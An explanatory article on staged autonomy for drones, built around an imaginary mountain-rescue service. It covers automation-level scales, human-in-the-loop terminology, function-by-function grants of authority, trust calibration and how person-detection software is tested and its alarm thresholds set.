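# Staged autonomy in drone operations: from detection to advice to human-authorised action

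## What staged autonomy means and where it comes from

Staged autonomy is a way of bringing artificial intelligence into drone operations. An organisation grants the system authority in steps, and each step depends on evidence gathered during the one before. At first the system only detects and classifies what its sensors record. Later it also recommends what to do, and finally it carries out an action once a person has approved it.

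An imaginary mountain-rescue service flies one drone about 200 times a year. Three people run each flight. The remote pilot flies the aircraft and is responsible for its safety in the air. The payload operator works the cameras, including a thermal camera that shows warm bodies against cold ground, and looks after the rescue pack slung under the drone. The mission commander decides where to search, whom to send and whether to drop the pack.

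The service begins with the perception stage. Software marks warm shapes in the thermal images that might be people, the payload operator judges whether each shape is a climber or a sheep, and the crew decides what to do next. In the decision-support stage, the software also proposes where to search next, and the commander accepts or rejects the proposal. In the stage of human-authorised action, the software picks a drop point near a casualty and releases the pack only if the commander approves.

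The stages follow this order because mistakes become more serious at each one. A false mark on the screen wastes a few seconds of the payload operator's time. A bad search proposal can use up a whole battery over the wrong valley, and a badly placed pack can hit the person it was meant to help. By the time the software can do that kind of damage, the service should have a long record of how accurate its detections are.

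### Ten levels and four functions

The habit of ranking automation in steps is older than drones. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles whose sensors and mechanical arms a person works from a distance. They wanted to know how an operator's control changes with the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the computer takes over and how late in the task it does so. Their scale has ten levels:

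1. The person makes every decision and hands the computer only the execution.
2. The computer sets out the options.
3. The computer sets out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it.
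7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

For drones, the important distinction is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the action goes ahead only if the commander approves it, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the commander objects. Human-authorised action is therefore level 5, and decision support covers levels 2 to 4. The perception stage doesn't properly fit any level, because software that only marks warm shapes neither offers options nor selects one. The scale ranks how decisions are made and omits the perception that precedes them, which is one of several reasons later researchers criticised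 single scales.

Sheridan himself helped to fill the gap two decades later. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four functions. Information acquisition is the gathering of data, and information analysis is working out what the data mean. Decision selection is the choice of what to do, and action implementation is doing it. Designers can automate each function to its own degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system may be highly automatic in gathering data and entirely manual in acting on them. The three stages then look like this for the rescue drone:

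| Stage | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Software scans the thermal images | Software marks and classifies warm shapes; the payload operator interprets them | Mission commander | Remote pilot and payload operator |
| Decision support | Software scans the thermal images | Software also estimates where the missing person may be | Software proposes a search area; the commander chooses | Remote pilot and payload operator |
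| Human-authorised action | Software scans the thermal images | Software also assesses possible drop points | Software proposes a drop; the commander approves or refuses | Software releases the pack |

Parasuraman and colleagues evaluate a given type and level of automation first by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and second by the system's reliability and the consequences of its wrong decisions. They do not assume that more automation is better. They put human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a payload operator who used to search the whole image now checks the software's marks, and may gradually stop looking at the unmarked parts. A service would miss this change in the operator's behaviour if it measured only the software.

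### In, on and out of the loop

Military and civil writers more often describe autonomy by where the person stands in relation to "the loop", a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Understanding "the Loop"* (Marra and McNeil, 2013) explains the loop for drones using the American military strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the action unless a person approves it. For example, a drone carrying a rescue pack cannot drop it until the commander approves. If the radio link fails or the commander is busy, the drone keeps the pack.

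With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The drone would announce a drop and release the pack after, say, twenty seconds unless the commander called it off. The commander can still prevent the drop, but has to notice the problem and act in time.

With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene, either because nobody is watching or because the person at the screen has too few seconds to respond. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons, treats a weapon whose supervisor has too little time to intervene as effectively out of the loop. It says that no fully autonomous weapon existed yet, and it classes C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as merely automatic. But it notes that commentators have questioned how effective the human supervision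 of C-RAM is, and quotes one of them, the writer Peter W. Singer, who says the operator has half a second to overrule the machine.

The three phrases seem to have arisen separately. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) traces "in the loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2003 the phrase had reached the debate on military drones, where the British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge wrote that commanders and analysts could not be taken out of the loop because, under the law of armed conflict, a human is expected to make the last assessment. "On the loop" entered American drone planning with a 2009 US Air Force document, quoted by Human Rights Watch. In it, the Air Force predicted that people would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on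 the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. By the time the Air Force replaced that document with its *RPA Vector* in February 2014, the phrase had spread well beyond it.

*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, defines the three terms for weapons. The report says that robotic weapons "are often divided" in this way, so the classification was already in use. But others adopted the report's wording, and DiNapoli still cites its definitions fourteen years later. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons uses different terms. As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, the directive calls a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". Its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers weapons with or without such a supervisor.

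Civil operators use the same words more loosely. In Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, an article for an Australian flight-safety magazine, Mitchell Bannink, the University of Adelaide's chief remote pilot, places most civil drones at the in-the-loop stage. Bannink means that people fly them remotely and make the decisions throughout the flight, which is much more human involvement than approving one action prepared by software.

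DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the loop vocabulary, partly because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. The objection is sound, but writers can address much of it by attaching the term to a named action, which readers can check, instead of calling the whole drone "human-in-the-loop". On a single rescue flight, the commander can be in the loop for the release of the pack while the remote pilot is on the loop for the route. Both are out of the loop for the tiny motor corrections that keep the drone level in a gust.

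### Edwards's six phases

The loop terms describe how closely a person is involved in a decision, but they don't specify when an organisation may reduce that involvement. Bill Edwards, who left the military in 2018 and now directs counter-drone operations and training at the company ENSCO, addresses this problem in *Disciplined Autonomy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He treats the maturity of AI on small drones as "a progression of earned trust" and divides it into six phases: Understand, Investigate, Decide, Normalize, Continuously Refine and Mature.

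Understand closely matches the perception stage. The system takes in sensor data and presents a picture, and people work out what it means. In Edwards's example, which would suit the rescue service, a drone finds a heat signature. This is valuable, but the crew still needs to know what the source is and whether there are other hazards around it.

Decision support begins in the Investigate phase. The system compares patterns and assesses risks, while people keep the authority to act. A risk assessment is not yet a recommendation, so this phase is mostly information analysis in the four-function model.

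The Decide phase is a problem because it combines advice and action. In this phase the system begins to "recommend or execute actions" within tight limits, which could mean suggesting a search area that the commander may ignore or changing the drone's course by itself. The phase therefore covers the rest of decision support, all of human-authorised action, and some actions that no person approves. Edwards insists that people keep the authority to escalate, and warns that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, is most dangerous in this phase. But a programme that granted authority by phase would move from advice to action without a separate decision to do so.

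The other three phases go beyond the three stages or run alongside them. Normalize covers routine autonomous patrols and flights beyond the pilot's sight. Continuously Refine covers retraining and revising procedures, which a careful service needs to do from the first day. In the Mature phase, people set the objectives and limits, and the system operates within them.

The framework provides no way to tell when a phase is over. For the Investigate phase, Edwards asks for "rigorous validation, red teaming, and procedural checks" (red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail), but gives no maximum error rate, no number of flights, and no comparison with what an unaided crew would have achieved. Edwards also says that most automation failures come from handing over decisions too early, but offers no data for this. The article is a practitioner's essay, and its warnings are sensible,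 but a rescue service that followed it would know the order of the steps without knowing when to take the next one. It would need an advancement criterion, a test fixed in advance that the evidence must pass before the system receives more authority.

### What "earned" has to mean

"Earned trust" is also hard to define, because trust is a state of mind that people reach in many ways. The standard account, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), reviews research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something, and it treats reliance as the behaviour that may follow from that attitude.

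Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it leads people to rely on the system when they should not. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. A drone crew with calibrated trust relies on the software about as far as its reliability under the conditions at hand deserves.

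Their review also gives reasons not to treat an operator's confidence as evidence about the machine. Reputation and gossip can shape trust before a person has used the system. In one study of an online service, Finnish customers were the most wary of a complex design and Icelandic customers were the most trusting of the same design. In a 1993 experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Choosing supervisors for their low complacency scores would therefore have favoured the people who missed more failures.

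If the rescue crew reports after a good winter that it trusts the software, the service has learned about the crew's attitude. That attitude matters because a crew that distrusts good software will ignore it, but the crew's trust cannot justify giving the software more to do.

The evidence also has to be about the function being trusted and the conditions in which it is used. Lee and See use "specificity" to describe how closely trust follows the parts of a system and the changes in its performance. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function according to its own record, so a good record of marking warm shapes doesn't increase their trust in the system's search proposals. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as the situation changes what the system can do.

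Detection rates vary with conditions, so an average can mislead. Suppose there is one person to find on each of the 200 flights. On 160 flights the ground is snow, and the software marks the person 95% of the time. On the other 40 the drone flies over sun-warmed rock, where bodies stand out less, and the software marks the person 60% of the time. Overall, it marks 176 of the 200 people, or 88%. That average slightly understates how well the software works over snow and greatly overstates how well it works over rock. A commander who relied on it for a July search over rock would be using a system that misses two people in five. Reports should therefore give a separate detection rate for each kind of ground, with the number of flights behind it.

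The same applies to changes in the system. A new thermal camera or a retrained model may perform better or worse than the old one, but the crew will probably trust it just as much either way. Last winter's flights only tested the version in use then, so the service has to test the new one before it can rely on that record.

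## Dividing a mission into functions and granting authority for each

An organisation has to divide a mission into functions, the separate jobs that a flight involves, and decide how much the software may do in each. It shouldn't grant authority to the drone as a whole, because a good record in one function is no evidence about another. The rescue service lists six functions: navigation, collision avoidance, detection, search planning, payload release, and lost-link response, which is what the drone does when it loses radio contact with the pilot.

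Civil aviation specialists also begin with functions. JARUS (2023), a group of civil drone regulators, published a method for assessing automation function by function. In a presentation summarised by the National Academies, Ellen Bass made allocating functions the first step in working out the minimum automation a drone needs.

A function is about the right size if the service could count its errors and hand it over separately from other functions. "Delivering the pack" is too broad because it combines choosing a drop point with releasing the pack, and software could do one well and the other badly. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy* (Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, 2022), a NASA paper on remotely piloted aircraft, splits each function again into four steps that closely follow the four-function model. A small service needs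 this further split only where work passes between people and software partway through a function, as in payload release.

For each function, the service then records how bad an error could be, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is to decide, and what evidence exists about the software. Other writers use similar criteria. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, says the consequences and reversibility of mistakes should guide design. Sakakeeny and colleagues list the time available, the uncertainty of the situation, the complexity of the task and the expertise of whoever performs it.

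For the rescue drone, the result might look like this (the figures, like the service, are imaginary):

| Function | Serious error | Can anyone undo it? | Time to decide | Evidence so far | Authority now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Drone flies into a slope | No | Seconds near the ground, minutes elsewhere | 400 flights on planned routes | Drone flies the route; the pilot watches and can take over |
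| Collision avoidance | Drone hits a rescue helicopter | No | A minute, shrinking to a few seconds | 30 staged encounters | Pilot steers while there is time; drone evades by itself in the last seconds |
| Detection | Software misses the casualty | Yes, if the crew searches again soon enough | Minutes | Marks 95% of people over snow, 60% over sun-warmed rock | Software marks shapes; the payload operator judges them |
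| Search planning | Drone searches the wrong valley | Partly; it can turn back, but has used up battery and daylight | Minutes | Comparison with commanders' choices on 120 past searches | Software proposes an area; the commander chooses |
| Payload release | Pack hits someone | No | A minute or more while the drone hovers | 60 trial drops over snow, in wind up to 8 metres per second | Software proposes a drop point and releases the pack if the commander approves |
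| Lost link | Drone hits a ridge on the way home | No | None for the crew | 50 deliberate link failures at a test site | Drone flies home by itself on a path the pilot set before take-off |

At the same moment in a flight, this drone steers itself while the pilot monitors it, marks shapes for the payload operator, suggests a search area to the commander, and carries a pack that it cannot release without approval.

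Search planning suits software advice because the commander can reject a bad proposal with little lost, and every proposal adds to the record. Navigation has gone beyond all three stages, since nobody approves each turn, but automated navigation is also much older. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, already listed flying between set waypoints and returning to base after a lost link as proven capabilities that the military underused.

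The commander approves every drop because nobody can call back a falling pack, and a hovering drone leaves time to look. An experiment on weapon release offers some support for this division of work. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept final control over release, and with full automation. Pilots made more tracking errors under manual control than under either kind of automation, and they responded faster in a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper therefore recommends, based on performance alone, that pilots keep the final decision. Their faster responses suggest that they were still paying attention, but don't show whether they approved the right releases, which is what the rescue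 service most needs to know.

### When there is no time to ask

Requiring approval is a safeguard only where doing nothing is reasonably safe. If the commander doesn't respond to a proposed drop, the drone keeps the pack and no one is hurt. But if the drone waits for the pilot to respond to an approaching helicopter, the delay may cause a collision. The drone therefore evades the helicopter without anyone's approval, even though a collision is at least as bad as a misplaced pack.

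Sakakeeny and colleagues consider who should have the main role in keeping aircraft apart. When a possible conflict is still far off, air traffic controllers have that role. As the conflict gets closer, the role passes to the remote pilot, because a controller no longer has time to assess the situation and relay an instruction. In the last moments it passes to the aircraft, because the pilot has no time to react. If one pilot is flying several aircraft, software has to take over earlier. If the link fails, the aircraft has the main role throughout, since nobody on the ground can steer it.

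The rescue drone usually flies where no controller separates the traffic, so avoiding a collision is left to the pilot and the drone. The NASA paper does not specify when authority should pass from the pilot to the drone, so the service has to decide. It can get a rough answer by adding up the delays. If the pilot takes five seconds to notice the conflict and choose a response, the command takes one second to reach the drone, and the drone takes four seconds to get clear, then the pilot has to start at least ten seconds before the predicted collision. With less time than that, the drone should already be acting by itself. The service would want to measure these delays with tired pilots in bad weather, and add a margin.

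People still make decisions about such functions, but before take-off. The pilot chooses the height and path of the flight home while there is time to study the map. The Defense Science Board similarly suggests using mission planning to specify what authority the operator may delegate and what limits apply to the system's actions. Evidence that such functions are safe is also needed early. Shneiderman accepts that airbags and pacemakers must act without a person, but calls for extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring in use.

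### What a grant of authority contains

The last column of the table is too short to work from. A crew at night needs to know whether the software may propose a drop in this wind, over this ground, with the version installed last week. A grant of authority answers those questions in writing, for one function at a time. The grant for payload release might read:

- **Function:** propose a drop point and, once the mission commander has approved that point, release one rescue pack there.
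- **Software version:** drop planner 2.3, with detector 4.1 and the current thermal camera.
- **Area:** snow-covered ground inside the service's own district.
- **Weather and light:** wind up to 8 metres per second, no falling snow, day or night.
- **Limits on the action:** one pack per approval, at least 10 metres from any person the crew can see. An approval lapses after 30 seconds.
- **Expiry:** 30 April, or any change to the software or camera, whichever comes first.
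- **Fallback:** the drone keeps the pack, and the payload operator may release it by hand.
- **Responsible person:** the head of operations, by name.

Most of these lines follow from the evidence. The wind limit is 8 metres per second because the service has made no trial drops in stronger wind. The restriction to snow comes from a different row of the table, because the drop planner relies on the detector to show where people are, and the detector is much less reliable over sun-warmed rock. A pack released there could land on an unseen companion of the casualty. The approval lapses because people move, and a point that was clear when the commander looked may not be clear a minute later. The expiry date means someone must review the record before next winter, even if nothing has gone wrong.

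Where possible, the service should also build the limits into the software. If the drone measures the wind itself, it can refuse to propose a drop above 8 metres per second, so the crew doesn't have to remember that limit in a storm. *Mission Support for Drones* (Cullen, Williams and colleagues, 2017) proposes controlling drones through policies that operators can modify during a mission, because fixed controls are too inflexible for fast-changing situations. That flexibility could easily undermine a grant of authority. A crew under pressure might raise the wind limit to 12 metres per second to reach a dying climber, with no evidence of where the pack would land. A sensible compromise is to let the crew tighten limits in flight but not loosen them. The payload operator can still release the pack by hand, with the commander openly accepting the risk.

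The name at the end matters because an agent can have authority without responsibility. In the NASA paper, Sakakeeny and colleagues write that the agent with the main role in a task has the authority to perform it, but "not always responsibility". They ask, but don't settle, whether a remote pilot should still answer for an aircraft that has authority to act by itself. A service can settle this internally by separating two decisions. The commander answers for approving a particular drop, and the head of operations answers for letting this software propose drops under these conditions. If the head of operations weren't named, the commander would probably be blamed for a planner that the service should never have installed.

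### The case against level scales

The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop assigning each drone a level of autonomy, a quicker method that many organisations use. Its task force had reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" funded by the Defense Department and found them of little help to designers. A mission consists of functions that run at the same time and change from phase to phase. Each function has its own division of work between person and computer, so one vehicle can be at several levels at once. The task force also thought that planners had misread Sheridan by treating his levels as a roadmap, with each one a milestone for the machine to reach. He had devised them as a vocabulary for the state of the interaction at a given moment.

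According to the task force, programmes built on such roadmaps concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the people using it, and the military then had to fill the gaps with extra staff. The task force offers little direct evidence that this neglect created the need for extra staff. Its most striking staffing figure, 170 people to support one combat air patrol, appears in a passage about demand outgrowing what the system was designed for, which could have happened under any classification scheme.

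The criticism also applies to staged autonomy, because its three stages form a short scale that an ambitious manager could easily treat as a plan for increasing autonomy. The best protection is to apply the stages to one function at a time and accept that some functions should stay at their current stage. Detection, for example, may remain in the perception stage permanently, however accurate it becomes.

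The same level number can also mean different things, since the scales in circulation rarely agree, according to an article in War on the Rocks. At level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer suggests an option that the person may ignore. On the five-level scale that Sakakeeny and colleagues use, a level 3 machine acts without approval while a person supervises. In the car industry's scale, as Shneiderman summarises it, the driver hands safety-critical functions to the vehicle under certain conditions. A supplier that promised a "level 3" search planner could therefore be offering advice or a drone that flies off to search by itself.

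Shneiderman objects that a single scale treats human control as whatever automation leaves over. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that good design can provide a lot of both. In one of his examples, a phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the user previews the picture, can touch the screen to move the focus, and decides when to shoot. In another, a patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more pain medication, while the pump's sensors and software work out a suitable dose and prevent an overdose.

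Suppose one version of the rescue drone's drop planner shows the commander a point on a map with two buttons, approve and refuse. Another shows the predicted landing area and the people nearby, and lets the commander drag the point while the software recalculates. Both are at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the software acts only after approval, but the second gives the commander far more control. Shneiderman is right that the scale misses this, but he has no way to measure it either, and lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work.

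Another objection is that a scale leaves out interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during a task. It records who does each job but not what they need from each other to do it. The commander can't judge a drop point without seeing where the software estimates people are, and the software can't choose a good point until the payload operator has confirmed which shape is the climber. Even a function-by-function table can hide such links, which is why the snow restriction in the release grant had to come from the row on detection. The service can deal with this by listing in each row the other functions it depends on and what the crew must see or supply.

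Some researchers go further and argue from interdependence that the machine should be treated as a partner. Shneiderman attributes this view to Johnson and colleagues and rejects it, because he thinks computers should support people's work and that calling them teammates blurs who is responsible. The rescue service doesn't need to take a side, because it has to list the same dependencies either way.

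### Levels as a ranking

Even if much of this criticism is right, levels are still useful for ranking designs within a single function. A search planner that offers three areas is less automated than one that recommends a single area, and both are less automated than one that sends the drone there unless the commander objects. This ranking helps a service judge how large a step it is taking, although it doesn't measure how far apart the designs are.

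Whole systems can sometimes be ranked too, if one is at least as automated as the other in every function and more automated in at least one. Many pairs fail that condition. Imagine two drones, scored in each function from 0 (a person does it alone) to 3 (software does it alone), with 2 meaning that software acts after approval:

| Function | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 3 | 0 |
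| Information analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Decision selection | 0 | 2 |
| Action implementation | 0 | 2 |

Drone A scans the images and reports a casualty's position without anyone checking, but people plan and carry out the drop. With drone B, people search the images by eye, then the software plans a drop and releases the pack after approval. A's scores add up to 6 and B's to 4. If the two later functions count double, because their errors do more direct harm, B leads by 8 to 6. The scale provides no basis for choosing between these weightings, so neither drone is "more automated" overall.

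The service does not need an answer. Drone A may fail by missing a casualty whom nobody else is looking for, and drone B may fail by dropping a pack in the wrong place. The service needs different evidence about each of these failures, and a combined score would hide how they differ.

The people who developed these scales disagree with their critics about how much more a ranking can do. Christopher Wickens, who helped create the four-function model, defends it against the human-factors researcher David Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. Jamieson and Skraaning, also responding to Kaber, doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because its behaviour emerges from the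 interaction of its parts. They would rather build up knowledge from observation. Their caution seems wise for a drone crew in the mountains. The service can use a ranking to see that a new planner takes over more of the commander's decision, but it needs trials with the crew to learn how the commander copes.

### Tying a level to named functions

The dispute closely resembles the one over autonomous weapons, which governments and scholars have disagreed about how to define for more than a decade. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November, Lundgren and Wood (2026) propose starting from a deliberately broad base definition and adding terms as a particular debate or rule requires, rather than seeking one definition for every purpose. One refined version describes weapon systems "with autonomy of level n" in "functions x, y, z". Anyone using it to state a level of autonomy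 must also state which functions the system performs at that level.

Lundgren and Wood give a good reason for specifying which functions are automated. A system that automatically tracks a target after a person has identified it raises far fewer concerns than one that finds the target itself and then hands the tracking to a person. Both automate one function and leave the other to a human, so counting automated functions would not distinguish them. Lundgren and Wood also quote the researcher T. Dubber, who argues that each combination of domain, function, level and phase of conflict has its own profile of control, error, reversibility and moral risk. The rescue service's table reflects much the same reasoning for a single aircraft.

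Their definitions include the words "if properly functioning", because a rule about systems that *can* select targets might otherwise stop covering a weapon when it malfunctions. The limits in a grant of authority must likewise still apply when equipment fails. If the drop planner's wind sensor breaks, the crew still has to observe the wind limit, either by finding out the wind speed some other way or by keeping the pack on board.

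The proposal doesn't specify a scale for "level n". Lundgren and Wood regard autonomy as a sliding scale, and ask anyone writing a definition to explain the levels immediately afterwards. Without that explanation, readers would again be confused by "level 3", even with the functions named. The rescue service should therefore say that its drone has level 5 automation in payload release and level 3 in search planning, both on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

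## Stage one, detection and classification

The rescue service says its detector marks 95% of people over snow and 60% over sun-warmed rock. To measure such rates, it has to run the software on real flights, establish independently who was on the ground, and count the errors for each set of conditions.

### Shadow running

The safest way to start is shadow running, in which the software processes live data but nobody acts on its output. The drone flies its usual missions while the payload operator searches the thermal video as before. The detector runs on the same video and saves its detections to a file the crew can't see. After the flight, a reviewer compares the detections with what the crew found and with what the rescuers later learned on the ground.

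The best-documented examples come from hospitals. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI system that first ran with its output hidden from clinicians. This let the evaluators measure its performance on real patients without affecting their care, and they used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, an article on software for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends locking the model during this phase and checking for delays, missing data and cases the model doesn't support. On a drone, the equivalents would be marks that appear after the aircraft has flown on, dropped video frames, and kinds of terrain missing from the training images. Hospitals have no standard method for such trials, according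 to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, so the rescue service would have to write its own protocol.

Shadow running is also the service's best chance to catch the software's misses. The crew searches the whole image without seeing the software's marks, so it will find some people the software missed. Once the crew can see the marks, its finds are no longer an independent check on the software.

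### Finding out who was there

The crew's finds are an incomplete record, because a person whom both the crew and the software miss appears in neither list. The service therefore also needs staged trials in which it knows where everyone is.

*Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on Učka mountain in Croatia. The researchers placed 150 markers across three zones and sent 78 volunteers to hunt for them, which spread people over the terrain while two drones searched it. The organisers asked each volunteer to note their jacket colour and search times. Some forgot, and others lost their internet connection and strayed out of their zones. In several flights the researchers couldn't tell individuals apart in the images.

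The detector was measured against labels that people had drawn on the images. These labels leave out anyone the camera couldn't see, such as a volunteer under a dense tree, so the test measures the share of *visible* people that the software marks. A search commander needs to know the share of all people on the ground that it marks. If the volunteers carry GPS trackers, the service can calculate both figures, and the gap between them shows how many people the camera failed to capture.

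### A rare target

Three rates describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people present whom the software marks. The software cuts each image into small squares called tiles, and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that it marks. Precision is the share of its marks that are people.

Suppose a search yields 10,000 tiles and one contains a person. The detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. On average it produces 9,999 × 0.005, or about 50, false alarms and 0.95 correct ones, so its precision is

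0.95 / (0.95 + 50) ≈ 1.9%.

The detector correctly classifies 99.5% of empty tiles, but more than 98% of its alarms are false because empty tiles far outnumber people.

Benchmarks hide this problem when their images contain many people. HERIDAL, a widely used set of aerial wilderness photographs, has 337 people in its 101 official test images. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, trained a detector that reached 78.6% precision and 84% sensitivity on HERIDAL. They also ran two versions of it on 18,759 images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Japan. One version marked 1,522 images and the other 1,377. People reviewed them all and passed four to the search teams. Wu-Murad was still missing when the paper came out. Many of the marks were on rocks and branches. The rarity of people probably explains much of the drop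 in precision, but the software also routinely failed to mark members of the search team, so its sensitivity had fallen too.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

A detector gives each possible person a score and shows a mark when the score is above the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people but produces more false alarms. If the rescue service could raise sensitivity from 95% to 98% by accepting a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 0.5%, the search would produce about 200 false alarms instead of 50. At six seconds per mark, checking them would take 20 minutes instead of five. That might overwhelm a payload operator in flight but be well worth a second reviewer's time at the base, since a missed climber may die.

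The service can decide how many false alarms per minute the crew can check, then pick the lowest threshold that stays within that limit on a set of trial flights. It should fix the threshold before testing it on other flights, because adjusting it to suit each test would make the results look better than they will be on a mission.

A detection threshold that works in one place may not work in another. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, set thresholds for a standard detector at one mountain location and applied them elsewhere. The detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. Even their better arrangement, which added a second model on the ground, averaged 0.64 false detections per image, or about 77 a minute at two images per second. Many of these could be the same rock in successive images, so software that grouped them would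 show the operator fewer alerts.

### A second look

The crew can cut false alarms by looking again from another angle or with another sensor. Suppose the second look has the same error rates as the first. The result depends on how the service combines the two looks and on whether their errors are independent:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of marking the person | False alarms | Precision |
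|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 95% | 50 | 1.9% |
| Both looks must mark the tile; errors independent | 90% | 0.25 | 78% |
| Both looks must mark the tile; half the false alarms recur | 90% | 25 | 3.5% |
| Either look is enough; errors independent | 99.75% | 100 | 1% |

Two looks at a tile are independent if an error on the first doesn't make an error on the second more likely. If they are independent, requiring both to agree raises precision from 1.9% to 78% but misses the person about twice as often. But a boulder warmed by the sun is still warm from the other side, so false alarms can recur, and if half of them do, precision is only 3.5%. A colour camera is a better check on a thermal one, because a warm boulder usually still looks like a boulder in colour.

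Misses can also recur, because dense trees may block the view from every angle. For this reason, *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* describes a method, airborne optical sectioning, that combines the images themselves before detection to remove much of the foliage, instead of merging the results of separate views. Venkat and Anjali report that an earlier drone using this method with thermal images found 38 of 42 hidden people and raised one false alert. It flew at only about 35 metres and one metre per second, and covered about six hectares in eight flights, so it suits a small patch of forest better than a whole valley.

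Running a second program on the same image is a much weaker check. Venkat and Anjali had a larger model on the ground rescore the 16 likeliest detections in each image. Sensitivity rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. False detections fell on average, but the change varied so much between locations that it could have been due to chance.

### Testing in unfamiliar conditions

The test flights have to cover places that do not appear in the training images. In the version of HERIDAL that Venkat and Anjali used, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. On a public set of thermal images, their own small detector found 32.7% of people when the training and test images came from the same recording runs, and 12.3% when they kept whole runs out of training. They had to infer the runs from file numbers and call the comparison exploratory, but the gap is large enough that the rescue service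 should reserve whole flights, and preferably whole valleys, for testing.

Light can matter even more. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) altered colour images from HERIDAL and a second rescue dataset to imitate smoke, dust, rain, flood water, darkness and other effects, each at three strengths. They tested three detectors with thresholds fixed on clear images. On clear images, the detectors found 74.5% to 89.1% of people. At the darkest setting, equivalent to dim dusk, none of them found anyone in either dataset. In the heaviest simulated rain, one detector still found 85.5% of people in the second dataset.

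Because simulated darkness differs from real darkness, Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran one detector on 300 real dusk and night images, where it found 2 of 759 people. The images showed city scenes unlike those used in training, which probably explains some of the failure. Extra training on moderately darkened images raised sensitivity at the darkest simulated setting to between 6% and 19%, depending on the detector. On the real images, the retrained detector still found only 4 of the 759 people.

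A thermal camera doesn't need daylight, but people can be hard to detect on hot days, when stony ground can be as warm as a human body or warmer, as Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*. They tested detectors on 1,988 thermal images from rescue and police operations and joint exercises. Their measure, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and summarises precision across different levels of sensitivity. It counts a detection as correct if its box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. The best detectors trained on their new alpine images scored 0.55, and the best trained on any existing dataset scored 0.31.

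Ten people, half of them experienced rescuers, also searched samples of these images, and all did better than the best detector. The comparison may favour the people, whose boxes needed only a 10% overlap to count as correct. They also had ten seconds per image, while the software took about three milliseconds. For now, the reasons to use such a detector are that it is fast and doesn't tire.

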